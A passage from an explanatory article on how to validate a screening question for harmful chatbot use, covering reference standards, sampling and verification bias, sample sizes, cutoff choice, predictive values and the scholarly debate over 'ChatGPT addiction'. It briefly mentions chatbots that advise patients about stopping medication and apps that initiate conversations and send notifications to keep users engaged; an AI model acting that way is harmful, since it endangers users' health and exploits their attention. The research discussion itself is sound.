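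- **Relatives** may notice lost sleep or withdrawal. But many know nothing about the chatbot, and some will blame it for ordinary teenage behaviour.
- **Chat logs**, shared with consent, show when the patient was awake and what the chatbot said about medication. They don't show whether the patient lost a job, and people with the most to hide may refuse to share them or delete parts.
- **Harm observed months later** doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of chatbots today. But people drop out of studies, and a patient in real trouble now may have recovered by then.

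Kassam-Adams, Marsac and colleagues (2015) used later harm as their standard for a true case in *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health*. They screened 290 injured children in hospital and checked some of them for post-traumatic stress symptoms six months later. An existing eight-item screener had a sensitivity of 88% in the sample used to develop it, but only 16% in the new sample.

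A combination of three measures found every child with persistent post-traumatic stress, but there were only seven among the 142 who completed the follow-up, out of 177 the researchers had tried to reach. The researchers relied on the children's own questionnaire answers at six months, so waiting six months didn't remove the need for a good way to identify cases.

A sensible study would use these sources together. The clinician would first decide from the interview alone whether the patient is a case, then decide again after seeing any chat logs and relatives' reports. The number of changed decisions would roughly indicate how many patients hadn't noticed or mentioned the harm. A panel could settle conflicts between the sources. Six months later, patients classified as cases should on average be worse off than heavy users classified as non-cases, and if they aren't, the definition is suspect.

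### Samples that inflate accuracy

Cases would be easiest to recruit from an online forum for people who feel addicted to chatbots, but comparing them with healthy volunteers who rarely use chatbots would make the test of the screening question too easy. Ewing's 1984 test of CAGE was too easy for much the same reason. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes such comparisons as setting "the sickest of the sick" against the "healthiest of the healthy".

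*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) examined 487 studies of medical tests, only one of which had no design flaws. It measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result among cases divided by the odds among non-cases. Comparing severe cases with healthy people multiplied this ratio by 4.9. An increase of that size would make a screener with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80% look like one with about 90% on both. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37.3, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the radiology review cites an earlier analysis of 184 studies that found a threefold exaggeration in studies that recruited cases and controls separately.

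Hospital records are another possible source of cases, and teams at Vanderbilt and in Denmark have already searched them for chatbot-related harm. But *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* warns that doctors choose whom to investigate further, so patients with a recorded result aren't typical of everyone who might have the condition. Patients whose psychiatrists mentioned ChatGPT in their notes probably had fairly obvious problems.

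Screening is also useful only for finding people whose problem isn't already known. Rice and Thombs (2016), in *Risk of Bias from Inclusion of Currently Diagnosed or Treated Patients*, found that only 5 of 89 studies of depression screeners excluded patients already diagnosed or treated. They cite an estimate that excluding these patients in primary care could reduce the positive predictive value from 27% to 14%. The effect on accuracy itself may be small, since Negeri and colleagues found slightly better specificity for the PHQ-9 among people confirmed to have no current diagnosis or treatment. Still, a chatbot study should exclude patients whose clinicians already know about the harm, or at least report them separately.

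Interviewing only the people who screen positive is another serious mistake, because the study then can't find any missed cases. Interviewing a few of the others helps only if researchers correct for the imbalance. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients and a scan for cancer:

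| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Abnormal** | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| **Normal** | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan seems to have found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors examined only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the five missed cancers represent about 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

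Real studies have the same problem. *An effective screening tool for uncovering degenerative cervical myelopathy* tested a questionnaire for compression of the spinal cord in the neck. Doctors scanned 82.6% of patients who screened positive but only 19.8% of the rest. Correcting for this difference lowered the estimated prevalence from 36.1% to 20.1%.

Many chatbot scales rely on students, partly because they are easy to recruit. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* mentions another scale for undergraduates, the Artificial Intelligence Dependence Questionnaire. A sample of students contains few people with severe mental illness, few parents of small children and no retirees. Results may not carry over even from one kind of student to another. Ko's group, for example, had to raise the cutoffs of the Chen scale for college students.

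### The groups a study needs

The main accuracy figures for a general clinic should come from consecutive primary care patients, meaning everyone who attends over a certain period, not just those who volunteer for a study about AI. Most of these patients will have no chatbot-related problems, and many will hardly use chatbots. The study must also include other groups, because the question could fail in ways that an average over primary care patients would hide.

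| Group | What the study should check |
|---|---|
| **Consecutive primary care patients** | How well the question works in an ordinary clinic |
| **Psychiatric outpatients** | Whether depression or mania alone produces a yes, and whether patients with delusions say no |
| **Adolescents** | Whether the examples fit their lives, and how their answers compare with their parents' |
| **Companion-app users** | Whether the question confuses affection for a chatbot with harm |
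| **Heavy users at work** | Whether long hours alone produce a yes |
| **Disabled people who use chatbots for access** | Whether the question confuses needing a tool with being harmed by it |

Negeri and colleagues left out patients from psychiatric settings because depression screening is meant to find unrecognized depression. That reason doesn't apply here, since a psychiatrist who knows about a patient's depression may not know that the patient uses a chatbot.

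Researchers should report each group's results separately. If they recruited 200 companion-app users and 200 office workers and combined them with the clinic patients, the overall prevalence would depend more on their recruitment targets than on how common the condition is. They also shouldn't classify all heavy users at work, or all disabled users, as non-cases. Some of them will have been harmed, so researchers should use the interview to decide who is a case.

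### When equally affected people answer differently

Even in a good sample, equally affected people from different groups may answer a question differently. Volk and colleagues found this problem, called item bias or differential item functioning, in CAGE.

The draft question about missed work, classes, appointments or plans may detect harm better in some groups than in others. Suppose 100 employees and 100 retired people have been harmed to the same degree. Because the employees have more commitments to miss, 80 of them report missing at least one, compared with 40 of the retired people. The question's sensitivity is 80% for employees and 40% for retired people, but a study that combined them would report 60%, which is wrong for both groups. A question about being unable to manage without a chatbot could instead produce false positives, because a blind user might say yes without having been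 harmed.

A difference in average scores doesn't prove this kind of bias. Vasiliu reports that men scored higher than women on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. Men may have more trouble with ChatGPT, or men and women with the same trouble may answer differently. To find out, researchers have to compare the answers of men and women who are equally affected.

With a long questionnaire, researchers usually match people on their total score. A screener of one or two questions has no useful total, so they would need to use the interviewer's rating of how severe the harm is. They can then test whether a person's group helps predict their answer once severity is known. Under the criteria in *COSMIN guideline for systematic reviews of patient-reported outcome measures version 2.0* (Mokkink, Elsman and Terwee, 2024), the bias is unimportant if this improvement in prediction, measured by McFadden's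 *R*², is below 0.02.

A small statistical effect can still matter to patients, so the study should also report sensitivity and specificity for each group. Differences between groups don't always go in the expected direction. Negeri and colleagues found that the PHQ-9's specificity was typically five percentage points higher in people aged 60 or over, although many had assumed that screeners work less well in older people.

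### How many patients?

The number of true cases determines how precisely a study can measure sensitivity. If researchers expect a sensitivity of 85% and want a 95% confidence interval of about ten points on either side, the usual formula gives

1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.10² ≈ 49 true cases.

Nobody knows how common harmful chatbot use is in primary care. If the prevalence were 3%, researchers would need about 1,630 patients to expect 49 cases. At 10%, they would need 490. Narrowing the margin of error to five percentage points would require 196 cases, which means recruiting more than 6,500 patients at 3% prevalence.

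Even with 1,630 patients, about half of studies would find fewer than 49 cases by chance. Roughly 1,950 patients would give a 90% chance of finding at least 49. That is enough cases for only one sensitivity figure. Measuring sensitivity equally well in adolescents and in psychiatric outpatients would take another 49 cases from each group.

Many studies of established screeners are smaller than this. The depression studies in Rice and Thombs's review had a median of 224 participants and 37 cases. With 37 cases, the margin around a sensitivity of 85% is 11 to 12 points.

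Interviewing 1,630 people is expensive, so researchers often use two-phase sampling. Everyone answers the screener, then clinicians interview everyone who screens positive and a random share of those who screen negative. In the analysis, each interviewed negative counts for several people. A German national survey used this method and interviewed half of the negatives (*Psychiatric disorders and urbanization in Germany*). In a refugee camp in Lebanon, researchers screened 748 adults and clinicians interviewed 194 of them, both positives and negatives (*A two-phase approach for the identification of refugees with priority need*).

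If the screener in the chatbot study had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%, about 358 of the 1,630 patients would screen positive, including 42 of the 49 true cases. The other seven cases would be among the 1,272 patients who would screen negative.

| Negatives interviewed | Total interviews | Approximate margin around 85% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| **All** | 1,630 | 10 points |
| **Half** | 994 | 14 points |
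| **A quarter** | 676 | 19 points |

Interviewing only a quarter of the people who screen negative greatly reduces the number of interviews, but it also makes the sensitivity estimate much less precise. Clinicians would expect to find only about two missed cases, and each would count as four. Finding two would give a sensitivity of 84%, while finding one would give 91%. Cronin and Vickers warn about this problem with an example in which finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%.

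Screening more people doesn't solve the problem. To restore a ten-point margin while interviewing half the negatives, researchers would need to screen about 3,000 patients and interview more than 1,800 of them, which is more interviews than in the original plan.

A better approach is to choose which patients to interview using a longer questionnaire that includes the screener and asks about sleep, distress, neglected duties and time with chatbots. Suppose it flagged 40% of patients and caught 48 of the 49 cases. Interviewing everyone it flagged, plus a quarter of the rest, would take about 900 interviews and give a margin of about 12 points. This calculation assumes the longer questionnaire misses very few cases, so researchers should test it in a pilot study first.

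Researchers can also choose whom to interview at random, regardless of their screening answers. In one study, 3,289 pregnant women completed a checklist for post-traumatic stress, and researchers randomly selected about a fifth for a diagnostic interview (*Validity of the posttraumatic stress disorders (PTSD) checklist in pregnant women*). Random selection avoids weighting and makes blinding easier, but it works poorly for rare conditions. At a prevalence of 3%, the 633 women in the final analysis would have included only about 19 cases.

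### Current standards for such a study

STARD 2015, now in version 1.1, lists what a report of an accuracy study should contain, including why the researchers chose their reference standard, whether the assessors knew the screener results, how severe the cases were, and what other diagnoses the non-cases had. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) stresses that the list is for reporting and can't show whether a study was well designed.

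QUADAS is the tool for judging bias in studies of diagnostic tests. With the current version, *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), reviewers imagine an ideal study of the question and then look for bias in the participants, the test, the target condition and the analysis. Reviewers usually apply it to finished studies, but a team planning a chatbot study could use it to find faults in their design before recruiting anyone.

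COSMIN covers questionnaires more generally. Version 2.0 of its guideline, which comes with version 3.0 of its risk-of-bias checklist, treats content validity as the most important property. Content validity is whether the questions are relevant, complete and understandable.

A questionnaire could meet the COSMIN criteria and still miss many cases or produce many false alarms when used as a screener. For agreement with a reference standard, one of the accepted thresholds is an area under the curve of 0.70, which means that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case about 70% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

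### Testing again as chatbots change

A chatbot can change overnight, whereas a drink of whisky contains the same alcohol as it did when Ewing tested CAGE. In the week after Replika removed its role-play feature, more users would probably have answered yes to a question about feeling upset without the app, because of the company's decision rather than a change in the users. Vasiliu also describes chatbots, such as those on Character.AI, that start conversations and notify users by email. If more products did this, patients who never planned to chat late at night might start losing sleep.

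Changing the question can also require new validation. Mokkink and colleagues treat each version of a questionnaire as a separate instrument, including versions with different answer options or a different way of asking. By that rule, reading the draft question aloud instead of showing it on a tablet creates a new instrument, and replacing Character.AI with a newer app in the examples probably does too. But repeating a study of 1,630 patients for every new app would be unreasonable. A few cognitive interviews should be enough to check new examples, while a spoken version or a translation needs its own comparison with clinical interviews.

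Questions about consequences should age better than questions about features, since missing work will still be a problem when today's apps are gone. But the positive predictive value, the share of people screening positive who are true cases, may change even if the wording works as before. Clinics could measure it to within about ten percentage points each year by interviewing about 100 consecutive patients who screen positive. These interviews wouldn't reveal a new kind of harm among people who answer no, so researchers would still need to interview some of them, especially after a major change in how chatbots behave.

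Recruiting enough patients could take a year or more, and the chatbots may change in the meantime. Researchers should therefore record which chatbot each patient used and when, and check whether the question worked equally well at the beginning and end of the study.

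## Where should the cutoff go?

Once researchers have screening answers and interview results, they must decide which answers count as positive. With the draft question, a clinic could follow up everyone who has missed even one thing because of a chatbot, or only people who have missed at least five. With the lower cutoff, the clinic would find more of the patients in trouble but also send more of the others to an assessment they don't need.

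### Missed cases against false alarms

Researchers usually show this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. For each cutoff, they plot sensitivity on the vertical axis against the share of non-cases wrongly flagged (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal axis. A perfect screener would reach the top left corner, where it catches every case and flags nobody else, while guessing produces a diagonal line.

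No chatbot screener seems to have a published accuracy curve based on clinical interviews, but the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, scored from 0 to 27, has a well-studied one. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* (Köse, Petzold and colleagues, 2025) derives the PHQ-9's average accuracy at each cutoff from Negeri and colleagues' data. The last two columns apply those figures to 10,000 imaginary patients, 200 of whom have depression.

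| Cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 94% | 54% | 12 | 4,508 |
| **8** | 87% | 73% | 26 | 2,646 |
| **10** | 81% | 83% | 38 | 1,666 |
| **12** | 72% | 89% | 56 | 1,078 |
| **15** | 52% | 94% | 96 | 588 |

(These averages allow for differences between studies, so at the usual cutoff of ten they are a little below the 85% that Negeri and colleagues reported for both measures.)

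Raising the cutoff from 10 to 15 would spare 1,078 people an unnecessary assessment but miss 58 more people with depression. The curve can't show whether that tradeoff is worthwhile.

### What the Youden index assumes

Most researchers choose the cutoff with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12* (2008) explains that this is the point on the curve furthest above the diagonal. For the PHQ-9 figures above, the index is highest at ten (0.81 + 0.83 − 1 = 0.64). *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* (2025) lists several alternatives, such as the point closest to the top left corner or the highest product of sensitivity and specificity. Both of those also give ten here, because they too give sensitivity and specificity equal weight.

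The Youden index gives equal weight to a percentage point of sensitivity and a percentage point of specificity. Among these 10,000 patients, one point of sensitivity is two people with depression, and one point of specificity is 98 people without it, so the index counts one missed case as equal to 49 false alarms. Lowering the cutoff from 12 to 10 adds about 33 false alarms for each extra case found, which raises the index. Lowering it further to 8 would add about 82 for each extra case, which would reduce the index.

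*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the exchange rate also changes with prevalence. If a quarter of patients have the condition, a missed case counts as much as three false alarms. If three quarters have it, a false alarm counts as much as three missed cases. The two errors have equal weight only when half of the patients have it. Smits points out that an oncologist is unlikely to care less about missing lung cancer in a woman just because the disease is rarer in women.

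Giving every error the same weight isn't neutral either, because when a condition is rare it favours declaring everybody healthy.

Somebody has to judge how bad each error is. If a false alarm takes ten minutes of conversation, 49 of them take about eight hours. A clinic might be willing to spend that time to find one man who has stopped his medication because of a chatbot, but not to find one student who has missed two seminars.

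Smits accepts that the Youden index can suit screening for a rare condition when a positive result leads only to a visit to a doctor. He objects to using it by default, and notes that a rough judgment about which error matters more is often enough. Another option is to fix the specificity in advance and accept the resulting sensitivity. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* (2024) applies this approach to antibody tests.

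The default cutoff, the one with the highest Youden index, can miss many cases. *Detection of unsafety in families with parental and/or child developmental problems* (2016) compares three cutoffs on a questionnaire for predicting reports of child maltreatment. The default caught only 52% of the families with a later report. A lower cutoff caught 95% but wrongly flagged 61% of the other families. Few people would want to leave the tradeoff between missed families and false alarms to a formula.

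### Cutoffs from small samples

The best cutoff in one study may also be due to chance. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, treated the 44,503 people in Negeri and colleagues' data as a complete population. The Youden index in that population was highest at a cutoff of eight, rather than ten, because they pooled studies with different types of interview and ignored sampling weights. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and picked the best cutoff in each sample.

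| People in each sample | Range of "best" cutoffs | Samples that chose 7, 8 or 9 | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 2 to 21 | 45% | 6.4 points |
| **1,000** | 5 to 11 | 79% | 1.8 points |

Every sample came from the same population, so only chance made the results differ. A sample of 100 contains only about ten people with depression, and one or two unusual scores can move the best cutoff a long way. Sensitivity is overestimated because the researchers choose the cutoff that best suits those ten people, then measure sensitivity in the same ten. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cutoff at eight beforehand, the average overestimate almost disappeared, even in the smallest samples.

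Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression screeners, in which 76% of the studies found a best cutoff that differed from the standard one, and 40% of those recommended using the new cutoff. Many researchers conclude that their patients need their own cutoff, although chance could explain the difference. Chance may also explain the higher cutoffs that Ko's group set for college students, based on 216 people.

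A chatbot study with 49 true cases would have about as many cases as this experiment's samples of 500, which overstated sensitivity by an average of 2.2 points. That is tolerable, but choosing the cutoff in one group of patients and measuring its accuracy in another would be better. The researchers should also publish the results for every cutoff, so that others can combine studies or give different weights to missed cases and false positives.

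The best cutoff also depends on the reference standard. Negeri and colleagues found that the best PHQ-9 cutoff was ten when clinicians used semi-structured interviews but eight with fully structured ones. A cutoff for harmful chatbot use would similarly depend on how much harm the interviewers required to count use as harmful.

### Ten thousand patients

Suppose a chatbot screener has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity, as good as the PHQ-9, and that 2% of a clinic's 10,000 patients have harmful chatbot use. The 2% is an assumption. The other two columns show the results if specificity is 95% or if prevalence is 20%, as it might be in a specialist clinic.

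| | 2% prevalence, 85% specificity | 2% prevalence, 95% specificity | 20% prevalence, 85% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True cases** | 200 | 200 | 2,000 |
| **True positives** | 170 | 170 | 1,700 |
| **False positives** | 1,470 | 490 | 1,200 |
| **Share screening positive** | 16.4% | 6.6% | 29% |
| **Positive predictive value** | 10% | 26% | 59% |

In the first column, only 170 of the 1,640 people who screen positive are true cases. The screener wrongly flags only 15% of people without harmful use, but those people outnumber true cases 49 to 1. A clinician who told everyone who screened positive that they had a chatbot problem would be wrong about nine times in ten.

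A negative result is more reliable. Of the 8,360 people who screen negative, 99.6% have no harmful use. That is only slightly higher than the 98% among all patients.

When a condition is rare, raising specificity improves the positive predictive value much more than raising sensitivity does. Ten more points of specificity would more than double it from 10%, while ten more points of sensitivity would raise it only to 11%. Using the screener where harm is more common improves the predictive value even more, if the screener is equally accurate there.

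### Working back to the true prevalence

A health official who saw that 16.4% of patients had screened positive might announce that one patient in six had a chatbot problem, eight times the true figure. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Rogan and Gladen warned that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence and gave a correction. The positives consist of the true cases that the screener catches and the non-cases that it wrongly flags:

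share positive = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this equation for prevalence gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

prevalence = (share positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the clinic, this is (0.164 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.70, or 2%.

The formula works here because the sensitivity and specificity are known exactly. When a condition is rare, a small error in specificity can greatly distort the estimate. If the official believed that specificity was 86%, the estimate would be 3.4%. At 84% it would be 0.6%, and at 83% it would be below zero.

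The same weakness appears in real data. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, applied the formula to 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12 had tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The formula lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Much of the uncertainty came from the specificity, which was estimated from 32 women without HIV, one of whom had tested positive. A second false positive would have pushed the prevalence estimate below zero.

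Researchers can't make this correction for AI dependence because nobody has measured the sensitivity and specificity of the scales used to produce the published prevalence figures.

### Are most people who screen positive addicted?

Maraz, Király and Demetrovics (2015) made the same point about behavioural addictions in *The diagnostic pitfalls of surveys*. One widely used questionnaire for compulsive buying has a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 85.3%. At a prevalence of 4.9%, only 24% of people who score positive would be compulsive buyers. That figure also depends on a weak reference standard, because the original study counted people as "true cases" if they considered themselves compulsive buyers.

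Their other example is a scale for internet and computer game addiction, one of the few that researchers had checked against clinical diagnoses. It had a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 82.4% in a study of people seeking treatment. Maraz and colleagues calculated that, at a prevalence of 2.1%, only about nine in 100 positive results would be true cases.

The problem with this calculation is that the 2.1% came from a population survey that used the same scale. If specificity had been 82.4% in that survey, more than 17% of people would have scored positive even if nobody was addicted. Unless the survey used a stricter cutoff, the scale must have had a specificity of about 98% or more among the general public. The share of true cases among people who scored positive in the survey could therefore have been much higher than 9%, though it could also have been lower.

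The PHQ-9 has a similar discrepancy. In the US health survey that Köse and colleagues analysed, 788 of 8,301 adults (9.5%) scored ten or more. If specificity were 85%, false alarms alone should have produced a larger share of positives than that. They concluded that specificity was probably higher in the general population than in the diagnostic studies. One possible reason is that many participants in those studies were medical patients, and physical illness can also cause tiredness and poor sleep, which count towards the score. After correcting for errors, they estimated that around 4% of adults had depression, with a plausible range of 0% to 15%.

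Maraz and colleagues are right that a positive survey result is poor evidence of addiction when addiction is rare. Even with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, half of the positives would be false at a prevalence of 1%. But a specific figure such as 9% holds only if a scale works as well in a survey as it did in a clinic. A chatbot screener tested on patients would need to be tested again before being used in a national survey.

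### Counting positives overstates depression

The number of people who screen positive on the PHQ-9 can also be far from the number who have depression. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (Levis, Benedetti and colleagues, 2020) combined 44 studies in which 9,242 people completed both the questionnaire and a semi-structured interview. With the usual cutoff of ten, 24.6% screened positive, but only 12.1% had major depression according to the interviews.

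The questionnaire overestimated prevalence most where depression was rare. In studies where fewer than 10% of people were depressed, its estimate was on average 3.8 times as high as the one from interviews. Where at least 20% were depressed, it was 1.3 times as high.

Raising the cutoff to 14 brought estimates closest to those from the interviews on average, but in individual studies they ranged from 19 percentage points too low to 30 points too high. Levis and colleagues found no characteristic of the studies or participants that explained these differences, so researchers couldn't predict whether a new study's estimate would be too high or too low.

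A questionnaire and an interview may give similar prevalence figures while identifying different people. In a German survey of 4,483 adults, the PHQ-9 put the prevalence of current depression at 2.7% and a structured interview put it at 3.9%. Only 54.5% of the people whom the PHQ-9 classified as depressed also met the interview's criteria for depression (*Current major depressive syndrome measured with the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* (2015)). A plausible prevalence figure for harmful chatbot use would therefore be weak evidence that a screener works.

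Campaigners for better services might welcome a high figure, but Brett Thombs, who worked on the study of 44 samples, told PsychiatryOnline that "We don't need to exaggerate estimates of prevalence" to make it clear that many people already can't get the mental health care they need.

### A second test for people who screen positive

A clinic can reduce false alarms by giving everyone who screens positive a second test. Suppose the second test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the clinic gives it to the 1,640 people who screened positive in the first column above. It would confirm 153 of the 170 true cases and wrongly confirm 147 of the 1,470 false positives. The positive predictive value would rise from 10% to 51%, but the clinic would miss 47 of the 200 true cases instead of 30.

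This calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. Among people without harmful use, those wrongly flagged by the first test must be no more likely than the others to be wrongly flagged by the second. The same must hold for missed cases.

Two screening tests are often wrong about the same patients. Levis, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination with the PHQ-9*, examined a common procedure in which patients answer the first two questions of the PHQ-9 and complete the rest only if they score at least two points. Specificity was 67% for the two questions alone, 85% for the full questionnaire, and 87% for the combination, which had a sensitivity of 82%. If the errors had been independent, the combination's specificity would have been about 95%.

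This is hardly surprising, since the short version consists of questions from the long one. The procedure barely reduces false alarms, but it still saves time because 57% of patients don't have to complete the full questionnaire.

A chatbot screener followed by a longer chatbot questionnaire could have the same weakness. If the questionnaire also wrongly flagged half of the 1,470 people the screener had wrongly flagged, the positive predictive value would reach only 17%. The programmer who missed dinner because of a deadline would probably report the missed dinner on both forms. Asking her what happened that evening would be more likely to correct the mistake.

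### Cutoffs that ignore who is harmed

Some researchers set a cutoff without checking it against interviews. *Addiction-Like Mobile Phone Behavior* (2018), a Swedish study of phone dependence, states that its 80% cutoff was arbitrary. Other methods look more scientific but also lack a check against interviews.

One option is to use the midpoint of the scale, so that anyone who agrees more than they disagree counts as a case. The result depends on how strongly the developers worded the statements. Far more people will agree with "I like having a chatbot available" than with "I can't cope without a chatbot", though the midpoint is the same for both. Satchell and colleagues also used a midpoint rule in their satirical questionnaire about friends.

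Another method counts as a case everyone who scores more than one or two standard deviations above the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff of one standard deviation flags about 16% of people and a cutoff of two flags about 2%, regardless of how many of them chatbots have harmed. If harm doubled the following year and researchers recalculated the cutoff, they would report roughly the same prevalence.

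Statistical clustering, such as the latent class analysis behind the Social Media Disorder Scale, can divide people into groups even when those people differ only by degree. Similarly, one could sort adults into short, medium and tall without finding three kinds of people.

These methods can help a research team decide whom to interview first, but they can't show that people above the cutoff are worse off than people below it. Even a cutoff based on interviews doesn't mark a natural boundary. Levis and colleagues note that people above almost any PHQ-9 cutoff will be more impaired on average than those below it, but that no single score has been shown to mark where impairment begins.

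### A yes-or-no question has a cutoff too

A yes-or-no question has no score to divide, so its wording sets the cutoff. If Jakiene and colleagues had left the word "significantly" out of their question about impairment, more students would probably have said yes, and fewer would have if they had used "severely" instead.

*Comparison of screening accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-2* (2020) shows how much the cutoff can matter even when the topic stays the same. Researchers scored two depression questions in different ways for 303 pregnant women and compared the results with a longer questionnaire. Counting any positive answer to either question caught every woman with probable depression early in pregnancy, but it also flagged 32% of the others. Requiring a score of at least three caught 57% and flagged only 3% of the others. Based on these percentages, only seven women had probable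 depression, so the sensitivity figures are very rough, but the difference in false alarms is clear.

Researchers have to rewrite and retest a yes-or-no question to change its threshold, which is another reason to ask how many times something has happened instead.

### One cutoff or several bands?

A single cutoff throws away information. With a cutoff of ten on the PHQ-9, a patient who scores 10 gets the same result as one who scores 27, and a different result from one who scores 9. Graded bands keep more of the difference. Applying Köse and colleagues' accuracy figures to 10,000 patients with a prevalence of 2% gives:

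| PHQ-9 score | People with depression | People without | Chance of depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0–4** | 12 | 5,292 | 0.2% |
| **5–9** | 26 | 2,842 | 0.9% |
| **10–14** | 58 | 1,078 | 5% |
| **15 or more** | 104 | 588 | 15% |

If a clinician knows only that a patient scored at least 10, the chance of depression is about 9%. The chance is three times as high for patients who score 15 or more as for those who score 10 to 14, but most people in the highest score band still don't have depression.

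The child protection questionnaire has four bands, and the differences between them are larger. Its published accuracy figures imply that about a third of families in the "very high" band had a later maltreatment report, compared with 12% in the "high" band, 3% in the "moderate" and under 1% in the "low". These figures probably overstate how well the bands separate families, because the researchers selected questions associated with later reports.

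Each boundary between bands is another cutoff that researchers have to justify, and each band needs enough true cases for a reliable estimate. A study with 49 cases divided among four bands might have only five or six in one of them. Bands are useful only if clinicians would respond differently to each.

For the draft question about missed commitments, three bands might be enough: none, one or two, and three or more. Researchers could merge the upper two if the interviews showed a similar chance of harm in both. But bands based on a count wouldn't suit a harm that may happen only once, such as stopping medication on a chatbot's advice.

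## How can a screener avoid treating ordinary use as illness?

A screener will flag some healthy people who use chatbots a lot, wherever the clinic sets the cutoff. Some psychologists see this as the main danger because they doubt that chatbot addiction exists. Others worry more about waiting too long for proof that it does.

### The case against "ChatGPT addiction"

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue that researchers are repeating a mistake made with earlier technologies, which often caused moral panics, especially when people adopted them suddenly. By early 2025, researchers had developed at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all based on criteria for substance use disorders. Víctor Ciudad compared this to "diagnosing dance addiction using the same criteria as heroin", according to Bursa's *Study* (2025).

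They argue that nobody should call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (real loss in daily life). They found no robust evidence of this kind for ChatGPT or similar chatbots. They fear that the label will lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

This is a strong argument against the scales, but a weaker one against the existence of harm. Evidence of harm is lacking partly because hardly anyone had looked for impairment with clinical interviews. In the similar case of social media, Ciudad's team accepts that problematic use can cause real suffering, according to Diari Valencia's *UV debunks myth about social media*.

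Newer research hasn't established an addiction either. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with these machines, but conclude that the studies don't demonstrate true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

Shen and colleagues wrote their study of Reddit posts partly as a reply to the sceptics. Many of the posts described conflict with other activities, the sort of consequence the sceptics had said was missing. One user spent whole days writing prompts and reading stories about their characters, and their schoolwork suffered.

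Three coders, all with backgrounds in computer science, classified what these users had written about themselves, but nobody assessed the users. Shen and colleagues present the results as evidence for a distinct addiction, which seems too strong. The posts show that some people believe a chatbot is disrupting their lives, but a clinician might find that depression or something else explains part of the disruption.

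### The case for an early warning

Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?*, want researchers to investigate addiction to ChatGPT before there is firm proof of it. Their main reason is that ChatGPT responds at once, gives every question a serious answer and can draw on earlier conversations, which can make talking to it more rewarding and much easier than talking to a person.

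They also describe a workplace cycle in which someone finishes tasks faster with ChatGPT, enjoys the achievement, takes on more, and then needs ChatGPT to keep up. The benefits may be immediate while the harm takes longer to appear, so researchers who wait for obvious cases of harm might start too late.

Instant answers and patience are qualities of a good tutor, though they could also plausibly hook people. Explaining how a product could do this is not evidence that it does. Yankouskaya and colleagues write that fears of addictive AI "lack sufficient evidence or compelling arguments", and they use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependence, without applying formal diagnostic criteria.

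The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Raian Ali, one of the three who called for an early warning, also worked on *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically* (Montag, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which critically discusses the term "ChatGPT addiction".

### Allen Frances: ask early, diagnose late

Before DSM-5 came out, the psychiatrist Allen Frances, who led the task force for DSM-IV, warned in Psychiatric Times' *Internet Addiction* that internet addiction could become the next fad diagnosis. He wrote that addicts keep going even though they get little pleasure from it and it does them severe harm. Most people who are glued to their devices enjoy them or find them useful.

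His favourite comparison is with caffeine dependence. In an essay for HuffPost, he explained that DSM-IV left it out because it is common and usually harmless, although caffeine is about as addictive as nicotine. A diagnosis would have labelled sixty million people mentally disordered to help the few whom caffeine makes ill. He thought a diagnosis of internet addiction would also help a few people, but doctors would misapply it to many others.

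Frances is far more alarmed about chatbots. In *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), he compares free chatbots to a drug pusher's free samples and calls dependence on them "probably lifelong and difficult to cure". Nobody can know that, because by his own account chatbots had been widely available for only three years.

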